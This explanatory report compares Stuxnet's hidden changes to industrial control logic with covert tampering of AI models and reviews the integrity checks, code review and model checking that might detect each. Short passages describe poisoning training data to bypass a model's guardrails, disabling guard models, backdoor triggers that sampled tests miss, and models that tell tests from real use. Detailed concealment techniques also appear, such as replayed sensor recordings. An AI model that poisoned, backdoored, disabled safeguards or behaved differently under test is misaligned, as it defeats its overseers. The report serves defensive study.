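# Stuxnet's hidden changes to control logic as a precedent for covert tampering with AI systems, and what integrity checks can detect

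## Controllers, AI models and integrity checks: the basics

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, altered the programs of industrial controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and hid the changes from the people running it. An operator would see normal readings on the display, and an engineer who opened the controller's program would see the normal listing, while the machine did something else. Could someone alter a deployed AI model just as covertly, and would the checks that engineers have developed for controllers detect the change?

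Hidden changes to control systems are a recognised hazard in industrial plants. The US standards institute NIST covers the security of computers that run physical equipment in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The incidents it lists include false information sent to operators "to disguise unauthorized changes". The concern is newer for AI. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that government and industry have given it less attention than keeping models secret or keeping them running.

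### What a controller does

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and sets valves, motors and other devices. It works in a loop called the scan cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the steps. The PLC first copies all its sensor readings into memory, and this snapshot stays fixed for the rest of the cycle. It then runs its program from top to bottom, taking its inputs from the snapshot and writing its results to another area of memory. When the program has finished, the PLC copies the results to its outputs, which drive the pumps and valves. After housekeeping, such as handling network traffic, it starts again. One cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

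Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a graphical language that grew out of wiring diagrams for relays. Each row (a "rung") has conditions on the left and an action on the right. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on checking such programs automatically, uses a real example: a controller that pumps water from a pool into a tank. The original has five rows, with start and stop buttons and a switch for manual running. Three rows are enough to show how it works:

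| Row | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pool sensor is wet and the tank's low sensor is dry | Switch the pump on |
| 2 | The pool sensor is dry | Switch the pump off |
| 3 | The tank's high sensor is wet | Switch the pump off |

The pump keeps its last setting until a row changes it. If the tank drains below its low sensor, row 1 applies on the next cycle and the pump starts. Some minutes later the water covers the low sensor and row 1 stops applying, but the pump keeps running because no row has switched it off. When the water reaches the high sensor, row 3 applies and the pump stops within a cycle or two. The order of the rows also matters. If the low sensor sticks at "dry" while the tank is full, rows 1 and 3 both apply. The PLC writes "on" and then "off" to memory, and only the final "off" reaches the motor.

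If someone deletes row 3, the rest still looks like a sensible pump program and behaves like one until the tank fills and overflows.

These rows are control logic, the program specific to this plant. The control logic runs on top of the firmware, the manufacturer's operating software, which manages the scan cycle and executes whatever rows the plant has loaded. A manufacturer can approve one firmware version for all its customers. But only the plant's engineers know what the control logic should be, so nobody outside the plant can supply a correct version for comparison.

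People see all this through other computers. Engineers use the engineering workstation to write control logic, load it onto the PLC and read it back. Operators use a display that shows readings such as the tank level and lets them change set points (target values). Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, describe a plant in levels, with pumps and sensors at the bottom, PLCs above them, and displays and workstations above the PLCs. A tank reading therefore usually passes through the PLC before it reaches the operator, and a program listing passes through the workstation's software before it reaches the engineer. Interference at either point can make a machine look normal when it isn't.

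The listing may also differ in form from what the PLC runs. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on control logic, explains that the workstation may compile the engineer's program into lower-level code before loading it. An engineer who reads the listing is trusting the workstation to show one that matches the code.

### What an AI model consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that language models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights at the end of training are what the model has learned.

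A checkpoint is a file, or often a set of files, that stores those weights. Developers save checkpoints during training and release one at the end. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. The report's example is a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can express only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse scale. The quantized model behaves much like the original, but not identically, and almost every number in the file is different.

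A language model also runs in a loop when generating text. It uses its weights to calculate the next word or word fragment from the text so far, adds that to the text and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed throughout.

A model needs other software before anyone can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such systems may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use tools. This report uses "AI control code" to mean all the code, settings and written instructions that run, steer, filter or monitor a model. AI control code is separate from the weights, so someone can change it without altering them. For example, some systems use guard models, which are additional models that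 screen prompts and check responses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that anyone who holds the main model's weights can trivially disable or bypass these guard models.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the plant, some closer than others.

| In the plant | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Control logic | Weights | Engineers write control logic and can read it; training produces weights, and nobody can read them row by row |
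| Saved program file | Checkpoint | A close match, apart from size |
| An engineer's revision | Fine-tuning | A revision changes chosen rows; fine-tuning can shift billions of weights at once |
| Compiling a program for the PLC | Quantization | Compiling should preserve behaviour exactly; quantization alters it slightly |
| Firmware | The part of AI control code that loads and runs the model | Firmware comes from the PLC's maker; this software often comes from several suppliers |
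| Set points, alarms and safety systems | Filters, settings and written instructions, also AI control code | A set point is a number with a definite effect; a model may follow a written instruction imperfectly |
| Engineering workstation | The computers that developers use to train, store and release models | The work is spread over many machines and sometimes several companies |
| Operators' display | Logs, monitoring tools and test scores | A gauge can measure a water level; no gauge measures whether an answer is honest |

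The difference in the top row of the table causes the most trouble. An engineer can say that row 3 of the pump program prevents an overflow, but nobody can explain a single model weight that way. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering with a model to be harder to uncover than tampering with ordinary code.

### Hashes, signatures, trusted copies and attestation

An integrity check tests whether something has changed without authorisation. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any size. Take two text files that each hold one sentence and differ in a single letter. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters for each, of which these are the first 16:

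| Contents of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3bf76b692 |

The different hashes show that the files differ, but not whether one letter or the whole sentence changed, where the change was, or whether it matters. In the pump program, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment and deleting row 3 would each produce a new and equally unfamiliar hash. If the original engineer forgot row 3, the hash will match every day even though the program lets the tank overflow.

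Someone who replaces a file may also be able to replace its recorded hash, so a hash alone may not reveal the change. A digital signature addresses this. The approver signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that hash.

Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017), in *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, saw both tools at work in a PLC made by Rockwell Automation. Its firmware updates came with a certificate that contained a hash of the firmware and carried the manufacturer's signature. The PLC checked the signature, computed the hash of the firmware it had received, and refused the update if either check failed. The researchers replaced the certificate with one they had signed themselves, copying all the other details, and the PLC rejected it. (The hash function was SHA-1, for which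 cryptographers can now construct two different files with the same hash, so a new design should use a stronger one.)

Govil and colleagues found that the PLC they examined did not verify that new control logic came from an authorised source. Some controllers have a physical switch that must be in programming mode before anyone can change the program remotely, but they observed that plants often leave it in that mode for convenience. NIST advises keeping the switch in the "Run" position except during programming.

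A trusted copy, or golden copy, is a version known to be authorised. Keeping the whole file, and not only its hash, lets an engineer find where another version differs from it. Comparing two versions of ladder logic may show that row 3 is missing, which is immediately useful, but comparing two model checkpoints may only produce a list of several billion numbers that have each changed slightly.

All of these check a file, but a correct file on disk does not prove that a machine is running it. Attestation is meant to provide that proof. Protected hardware in the machine records hashes of the software or data as it loads and signs a statement of what it recorded. A remote checker can compare the statement with the expected hashes. The checker still has to trust the hardware and its key, and the statement covers only what the hardware recorded, as it was at that time.

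### Three ways to find a change

Someone who suspects a hidden change can read the program or model, compare it with a trusted copy, or search for harmful behaviour.

Reading the program works well for the pump, since an engineer who knows the plant would probably notice at once that row 3 is missing. Govil and colleagues call manual inspection the naive approach and think it might be feasible for small sites with very simple logic. But even a short program can mislead a reader. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, examine a two-row stairwell-light controller supplied with a commercial PLC board. Its push buttons can never turn on the light. When someone presses one, an instruction switches a stored value from off to on, and the next instruction, because the value is now on, switches it off again within the same scan. Nobody had hidden the fault, yet the drawing does not show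 it. A model's weights are far harder to check by reading, because even the model's developers understand its inner workings poorly.

Comparing code or a model with a trusted copy does not require understanding how it works, but it does require a copy that an intruder could not reach and an accurate reading of what the machine holds. Govil and colleagues excluded attackers who control the operator's computer, as Stuxnet did, because such an operator could not reliably verify any code. Comparison also fails if the tampering happened before the trusted copy was approved. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, which gave users a way past its safety guardrails. A hash check on the finished R1 checkpoint would have passed because the developer's authorised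 version contained the problem.

Searching for harmful behaviour requires a definition of harm and a way to look for it, but no trusted copy. For control logic, model checking automates the search by exploring a program's possible states for one that breaks a stated rule. The full pump program has six on/off inputs, which gives 64 combinations in each cycle. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* reports a proof, found in about a twentieth of a second, that no sequence of inputs makes the pump run when the tank is full. If row 3 were removed from the three-row version, a search would find a sequence that does.

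Such a proof is reliable only if the tool translates the program accurately. An earlier version of the same tool loaded none of the rows when it read diagrams in graphical form. The pump never ran in the program it searched, so every rule about when the pump must not run passed. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* also reports a proof that the stairwell light is on only if the motion sensor or the button's stored value is on, but its translation left out the timer's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues, whose translation includes the timer, found that this rule is false because the light is designed to stay on for 20 seconds after someone passes.

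Testers cannot check a language model this exhaustively by listing its inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of 20 words, so testers try a sample, which may miss the trigger for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Language models also pose a problem that pump controllers normally do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before deployment.

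## How Stuxnet hid its changes from the plant's operators

Engineers read a PLC's program through a workstation, and operators monitor the plant through the PLC. Stuxnet falsified both views in two separate attacks on the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, which later accounts often conflate. Most public knowledge of the attacks comes from people who reverse-engineered the code. The security company Symantec published the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, in 2011. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) compared the code with photographs and film of the plant. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) follows investigative journalists in attributing Stuxnet mainly to the United States and Israel.

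### Two attacks on the same centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall rotor at close to vacuum pressure. Iran's model, the IR-1, normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the plant piped 164 of these centrifuges together into a "cascade" with 15 stages. One Stuxnet attack put more strain on the rotors by increasing the amount of gas in them, and the other did so by spinning them faster.

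The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to cope with the failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes so that staff could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure there, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to let out the excess.

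Stuxnet used the first set of valves to cut off 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges, by Symantec's count, including all those in the first two and last two stages, where the gas normally left. Gas kept flowing in near the middle, and Stuxnet kept the second set, the exhaust valves, closed so that the pressure would rise. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) found that the code continued the attack until the pressure near the inlet passed five times its expected value or a time limit of at most about two hours ran out.

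The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. Smaller PLCs set each motor's speed through a frequency converter, which is a programmable power supply. In one run, Stuxnet commanded 84,600 rpm, a third above normal, for 15 minutes. In the next, about a month later, it commanded 120 rpm, practically a standstill, and then a return to normal speed. The slowdown and return took 50 minutes together. Slowing down is also dangerous because the IR-1 normally runs above certain critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

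The code ordered these speeds, but the rotors may never have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the programmed rate of acceleration to estimate that a rotor would reach between about 79,000 and 83,000 rpm in 15 minutes. They thought the slow-down might lower the speed by less than 12,000 rpm before it ended. Either change could still have broken rotors.

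### A false program listing

The PLCs came from the German manufacturer Siemens. An engineering workstation communicated with them through a single file of shared routines, the communication library. Stuxnet renamed this library and replaced it with its own version, which had the same 109 routines. Ninety-three of them passed each request on to the genuine library, so the workstation kept working as usual. Stuxnet intercepted the other 16, including those for reading, listing, writing and deleting code on the PLC.

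Symantec's analysts worked out what an engineer at an infected workstation would have seen:

- On reading back a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the engineer got the original, because the library removed the additions on the way.
- On asking for a list of everything stored on the PLC, the engineer got a list without the parts that Stuxnet had added.
- On loading a new version of the main program, the engineer unknowingly loaded Stuxnet's code with it, because the library inserted that code before writing to the PLC.

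The last of these is the worst, because an engineer who suspects a PLC will naturally reload a program known to be good, and here that would have reinfected it.

This substitution defeated two of the three ways of finding a change. Anyone who read the listing saw the plant's original program. Comparing that listing with a trusted copy would have shown no difference, however carefully the plant had guarded the copy, because both contained the original program.

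The deception only worked on infected computers, though. Stuxnet's additions were stored unprotected in the PLC's memory, so an engineer who read the PLC from a clean machine would have seen them. Langner points out that an engineer could also have identified an infected workstation by searching for one file name with the tools that come with Windows. But before 2010, no defender knew which name to search for.

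Digital signatures did not expose Stuxnet either. The 2010 versions installed a Windows driver (a low-level program that loads with the operating system) with a valid signature, because the attackers had obtained the signing key of Realtek, a hardware company. According to Symantec's timeline, the attackers signed the driver on 25 January 2010, and on 16 July Verisign revoked the certificate it had issued to Realtek. Within a day, another security company found a Stuxnet driver with a signature from a second firm, JMicron.

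### False readings

A false listing deceives engineers, but the true readings during the overpressure attack would still have alarmed the operators, who watch the process itself. Stuxnet therefore recorded the PLC's inputs once a second for 21 seconds before it closed any valves, then replayed the recording in a loop until the attack was over.

Stuxnet replayed the recording at the start of the scan cycle, when a PLC normally copies the current sensor readings into memory. It had switched off this automatic copying and did the copying itself, using the real readings except during an attack, when it used the recorded ones. During an attack, everything that depended on the readings received the recorded values, including the operators' display, any software alarms and the plant's own control logic. The control logic kept running throughout, but Stuxnet stopped its commands from reaching the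 valves.

Suppose someone did this to the pump controller while its tank was half full. In every cycle the program would read the tank's high sensor as dry. Row 3, which switches the pump off when that sensor is wet, would still be in place and running, but it would never act. An engineer could read all the rows and find them correct. A model checker could prove that the pump never runs while the program receives a "wet" reading from the high sensor, and the proof would be valid. The tank would still overflow, because both checks rule out an overflow only if the readings come from the tank.

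As a safeguard, each exhaust valve at Natanz had its own small pressure controller, which was supposed to open the valve whenever the pressure passed a limit. But the PLC could change the controllers' calibration, which made them a weak check on the PLC. Langner tentatively concludes that Stuxnet recalibrated them to treat any pressure as normal.

Only the overpressure attack replayed recorded sensor inputs, and the method as written would not have worked on the smaller PLCs that controlled the rotors. Later writers often say that the rotor attack used recordings too. Aanonsen, for example, describes operators watching recordings made weeks earlier while the rotor speeds changed. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

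Stuxnet suspended the plant's control logic throughout the attack. Any display of rotor speeds read them from the PLC's memory, which only the control logic updated, so the display stayed at the last normal values. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so operators expected the reading to stay the same. A frozen pressure reading might have looked odd, because pressure fluctuates.

Symantec's analysts agree that the 21-second recording belongs to the overpressure code. Contrary to Langner's account, they say the later version also stored earlier rotor speeds and played them back to the monitoring software through the replaced library. The two versions' lists of intercepted routines give some support for this. The earlier version intercepted nine routines and the later one 16, and several of the added routines, judging by their names, read live values rather than program code. Langner's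 mechanism would be enough to explain a normal display without any playback, but the two could also have operated together.

Checking the display on a clean computer would have exposed the stale figure only if the replaced library supplied it. If the figure was in the PLC's memory, a clean computer would have shown it too. A speed sensor with no connection to the PLC would have given the true value in both cases.

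Langner thinks that experienced staff could also have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall. He expects that engineers with a reason to suspect the rotor speeds would eventually have used the diagnostic tools in their own software and noticed that the control logic was stopping for up to an hour at a time.

### Weeks of normal operation

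If a machine malfunctions on the day someone loads a new program, people suspect the program. The rotor attack avoided this by first observing normal operation. It counted speed readings within the expected range, at most 60 a minute, until it reached about 1.1 million, which took almost 13 days at the fastest. It began its first run two hours later and then left about 27 days between runs.

Once this cycle settled, the two kinds of run together took 65 minutes out of roughly 53 days, or about one minute in 1,200. An inspector who measured the rotor speeds at a random moment would almost certainly have found them normal, even with a perfect instrument.

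The overpressure attack had a more demanding trigger (the condition that activates a dormant change). McDonald and colleagues report that the cascades had to have been running for at least three days, and one of them for more than 35, unless their combined running time was long enough. Most pressure readings also had to be in an expected range, and the valves had to have stopped changing. They put the usual wait at about 30 days.

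Such conditions defeat ordinary testing. An engineer who ran a suspect PLC on a workbench for a week would have met neither trigger, and would have had no centrifuges attached to supply the right readings. Most PLCs never received the rotor code, because Stuxnet installed it only where it found dozens of frequency converters of two particular makes. Testing an infected workstation with some other PLC would therefore have revealed nothing. Researchers now use the term "ladder logic bomb" for malicious control logic that is added to a PLC's program and often stays dormant until a trigger occurs.

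### Damage that looked ordinary

Staff could see the broken centrifuges, but they were used to centrifuges breaking. Albright and colleagues cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, who put the failure rate at Natanz at up to ten per cent a year in normal operation. Official press photographs from 2008 show President Ahmadinejad in front of a control-room screen that marks two centrifuges as cut off, so Iran apparently saw no need to hide such failures.

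Langner argues that the attackers counted on this. If they had simply let the pressure rise, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers could have worked out the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. Instead, the overpressure code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges throughout the attack. Langner infers that it was meant to wear the rotors out early, with the breakages possibly coming after the attack had ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) similarly says that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

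That reading infers the attackers' intentions from their code, which is also consistent with other readings. McDonald and colleagues stress that at five times the normal pressure, the enrichment system could suffer significant damage and the gas could turn solid. Because the attack risked both, it does not seem especially gentle.

The rotor attack alternated between spinning the rotors too fast and slowing them down, so they did not all fail for the same reason. This would have made a common cause harder to spot. Aanonsen, relying on the journalist David Sanger, writes that the plant's managers blamed human error.

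None of the three ways of finding a change deals directly with this kind of concealment, because they all examine the program or its behaviour, and someone must first suspect the program. A good record of how many centrifuges usually failed could have helped the plant notice an excess.

### How it came to light

In November 2007 someone, still unidentified, submitted a sample of the earlier version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. None of the antivirus companies understood what it was. Langner explains that it looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, or at worst a pirated one. The only odd thing about it was that the copyright notice and licence terms were missing. It had no means of spreading except through such project files. More than five years passed before McDonald and colleagues published an analysis that identified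 it. (Nor is it the only such program to turn up late: Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, describes the recent discovery of one that falsified calculations.)

The later version spread by itself through networks and USB sticks, using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. This made it far more conspicuous to Windows malware researchers. On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. On 6 August Symantec reported that the same program could also insert code into a PLC and hide it there. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

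The discovery of Stuxnet did not begin with anyone reading control logic. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, gave a different account in November 2010, saying that vigilant staff had found the virus exactly where it was trying to get in and had prevented any harm. But a former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and had been following the published findings with curiosity. No public evidence shows that an engineer at Natanz found the altered program on a PLC.

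Even specialists who had all of Stuxnet's code found it hard to read. In the post that announced Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, one of the analysts explained that the code gave only a device's address, which did not show whether the device was "a pump, a centrifuge, a conveyor belt", and asked engineers with experience of large plants to get in touch. The link to Natanz depended on outside knowledge. Albright and colleagues noticed that Stuxnet restored a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz after its slow-down, and in 2008 an official who followed Iran's programme had given them exactly that figure for the IR-1 centrifuge.

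Langner at first assumed that the two attacks ran at the same time, and then that the simple rotor attack came before the elaborate overpressure attack. The overpressure attack came first. The 2010 versions still contained disabled parts of its code, which Symantec's analysts mistook in 2011 for unfinished work. These parts were left over from the version that had been on VirusTotal since 2007.

### How much damage it did

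Nobody has published the number of PLCs that Stuxnet infected, and nobody outside Iran has seen the plant's maintenance records. Estimates of the damage therefore rest on the IAEA's inspection reports, which count centrifuges and cascades without saying why the numbers changed. Albright and colleagues compiled these figures for the section of the plant with the clearest disruption, a group of 18 cascades called module A26:

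| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum, usually spinning but without gas | With centrifuges disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

From this and other evidence they concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. At the normal rate of ten per cent a year, the plant would have lost only around 220 in three months, even with the 8,692 centrifuges it had installed at its peak.

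Stuxnet fits the timing, and its speeds fit the IR-1, but other evidence fits less well. The number of cascades enriching uranium in module A26 had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six by November, before the sudden disconnections. The neighbouring module A24 hardly changed. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the months in question. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for, and the IAEA did not know. Albright and colleagues also considered whether a batch of badly made centrifuges was the cause, but found it strange that such a batch would have run for so long before failing. They concluded that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation".

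The same institute became more definite during 2011. In February, Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported it as saying that Stuxnet was believed to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. By October, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated the destruction as fact.

Others were more sceptical about Stuxnet's impact. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive", and judged that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who saw at best a temporary slow-down. It also notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years, but conceded that the problems in the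 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had an entirely different cause.

More recent figures repeat the old one. Aanonsen (2025) gives "over a thousand" centrifuges and cites the December 2010 report among the sources. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the record of a July 2025 hearing, the chairman says a thousand centrifuges were "reportedly" destroyed. The cautious version from 2010 describes the evidence best: an unusual number of centrifuges failed, and Stuxnet likely caused some of the failures. A better estimate would need Iran's records of which centrifuges broke and when, and even those would have to be matched against process data that Stuxnet had falsified.

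## Finding a dormant trigger in control logic: human readers and automatic provers

Stuxnet's additions never appeared on an infected workstation, so careful reading there would not have revealed them. A clean workstation shows the true program, including any malicious rows, but these do nothing until a trigger occurs, and a reader can easily mistake them for part of the plant's normal logic. Researchers have measured how often people miss planted faults in code and have built tools that search for dormant logic automatically.

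### What counts as a ladder logic bomb

Govil and colleagues introduced the term "ladder logic bomb" in 2017. It also covers malicious code in the other standard PLC languages, and code that acts as soon as someone loads it. The researchers see the concept as a generalisation of attacks like Stuxnet, and classify bombs by what starts them and what they alter:

| | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | External | A particular input reaches the PLC |
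| Trigger | Internal | A condition arises inside the PLC, such as a clock time or a fault code |
| Effect | Function | The program gains or loses some behaviour |
| Effect | System values | Settings such as the PLC's date or time change |
| Effect | Information | The program collects data about the plant and passes it on |

A logic bomb that switches off a pump at midnight, for example, has an internal trigger and changes a function. Stuxnet's rotor attack is harder to classify because the speed readings came from outside the PLC, but the attack began when a running total inside the PLC reached a set value.

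Such logic can resemble ordinary instructions or sit among the many subroutines of a large program. Its size is a poor clue to its presence. When Govil and colleagues tested four logic bombs on a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, the program's memory use rose by between 2.6 and 4.1 per cent, which an ordinary revision could also cause. They tried to devise a good measure of how hard a bomb is to find, but could not.

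### A contest for human readers

To see how people would cope, the same researchers ran a small contest. Six teams from universities and industry connected remotely to a virtual workstation, which had the manufacturer's programming software and a link to a real PLC in the laboratory. Each team received a manual for the system and three challenges:

- Find logic that read a sensor, altered the reading and could pass it on. A team could do this by following each sensor's value through the program and looking for code that used the value without needing it.
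- Recover the true reading of a sensor that malicious logic was changing.
- Find out why a program made the PLC stop with a major fault.

The researchers excluded one team, which had obtained an answer through a side channel unrelated to the malicious logic. Of the other five teams, one solved all three challenges, one solved only the first, and three solved none.

This result comes from too few teams to show that humans cannot find ladder logic bombs, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. One team in five succeeded completely, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 72 per cent for the true success rate. Some participants were also new to ladder logic, so their failures may only show that mistakes are hard to find in an unfamiliar language. However, the contest was easier than real life in one respect, because the teams knew that there was something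 to find.

In the challenge with the crashing PLC, a programming fault made the program try to use an item beyond the end of a stored list. The researchers included it because a bomb could cause the same kind of crash. However, it did not really test the detection of hidden logic, because an engineer already has a reason to look at a PLC that has visibly stopped.

The contest also did not measure false alarms. The teams received no clean programs to judge, so a reader who suspected every unusual row would have done well. In a plant, that reader would keep stopping production over harmless code.

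Govil and colleagues conclude only that finding such logic "is not a trivial task" and takes sound knowledge of the programming software and languages, which seems safe to accept. They also expect, plausibly, that it is harder still where a subcontractor wrote the program or nobody properly specified what it should do.

### Larger studies of code reviewers

There seems to be no larger published contest with ladder logic, but researchers have run bigger experiments on ordinary software. They planted a security weakness in code and asked developers to review it.

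In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 participants, most of them working in software. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Eighty of them reviewed a version with a textbook weakness that lets a user's input alter a database query, and 52 found it. The other 66 reviewed a version with a less familiar weakness that had the same underlying cause. The program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a negative number worked in the user's favour. Only 14 found it.

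The researchers then told everyone who had missed the weakness that the code contained one, and let them look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not, and 45 of those had been given code with the unfamiliar kind. Malicious control logic is probably more like the unfamiliar kind. A missing row in a pump program is wrong only because of what is connected to the pump, just as a negative holiday request is wrong only because of what holidays are.

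Reviewers are much more likely to find a security weakness when they are asked to look for one. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 150 reviewers examined a change containing two planted weaknesses. One exposed private information in a message and the other used an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 people simply asked for a review, one (3 per cent) found the exposed information and seven (21 per cent) found the outdated method. Of the 117 asked to look for security problems, 46 per cent found the first and 62 per cent found the second. Adding a checklist did not help further, even one tailored to those two weaknesses. One participant who had received no security instruction admitted thinking about the code's structure and readability instead.

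An engineer who reviews a pump program for tidiness may therefore miss sabotage that they would find if they were looking for it. At Natanz, nobody had much reason to look for sabotage in the control logic before 2010.

Readers also miss malicious code in parts of a program they do not open. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an audit in which five Python developers inspected 20 programs with malicious behaviour inside a function. When they saw only the main program and the function's name, they flagged none of the 20. When they could see all the code, they flagged 65 per cent and took about 15 minutes on average. The sample is again tiny, but the difference is large and easy to understand. PLC programs have a similar feature, the function block, which appears on the diagram as a single box with its own code inside.

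AI reviewers may be more thorough, since three AI models in *CyberDual* (2026) caught 85 to 91 per cent of the valid attacks planted in ordinary software.

All these experiments use faults that researchers chose, and nobody knows how those compare with the faults that reviewers miss at work. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examines real reviews of Google's Chromium OS. From more than 400,000 reviews, the researchers selected 516 that had caught a security defect and 374 that had missed one. These counts can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the researchers selected the groups for comparison and could only include defects that someone eventually found.

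### How a model checker searches a program

An engineer can also run the program instead of reading it, which works if the test triggers the hidden behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports that an automatic testing tool for ordinary software detected planted backdoors in 90 per cent of its runs on individual code changes and 83 per cent on complete releases. For one program, the rate on releases was only 39 per cent. The researchers attribute such low rates to older test set-ups that exercised the programs less well. Stuxnet's rotor code would have been very hard for any such tool to detect because it waited so long before acting.

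Model checking works on a mathematical description of the program, so it doesn't require waiting for a dormant trigger to fire. The three-row pump program is small enough to check by hand. Row 1 starts the pump when the pool sensor is wet and the tank's low sensor is dry, row 2 stops it when the pool sensor is dry, and row 3 stops it when the tank's high sensor is wet.

1. List the states. Between cycles, this program remembers only whether the pump is on or off. Its three sensors can each be wet or dry, which gives eight combinations. A cycle can therefore go in only 2 × 8 = 16 ways.
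2. State a rule. Here it is "if the high sensor is wet, the pump is off at the end of the cycle".
3. Search. Begin with the pump off, apply the rows to every combination of sensor readings, and note which states can follow. Do the same from each new state until no more turn up.

The complete program never breaks the rule, because row 3 comes last and always switches the pump off when the high sensor is wet. Every cycle the pump goes through is one of the 16 cases, so checking all of them covers any length of operation.

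Suppose someone deletes row 3. In one cycle, the pool sensor is wet and both tank sensors are dry, so row 1 starts the pump. In the next, all three sensors are wet and no row applies, so the pump keeps running, which breaks the rule. An engineer can replay this sequence, called a counterexample, to see the fault. If the program contains a ladder logic bomb, the counterexample includes the trigger.

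A real tank would take minutes to fill between those two cycles. The search has no model of the water, so the sensor readings can change in any way. It would even find a violation in a single cycle, with the high sensor wet and the low sensor stuck at dry. Including such unrealistic cases is usually an advantage, because sensors fail and an attacker may choose an unlikely combination of readings.

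Listing every state soon becomes impossible. A whole number stored in 32 bits has more than four billion possible values, and two such numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations. Modern tools instead treat each number as an unknown, as in school algebra. They turn the program and the rule into a formula, and a program called a solver looks for values that break the rule.

### A fault that appears after a million cycles

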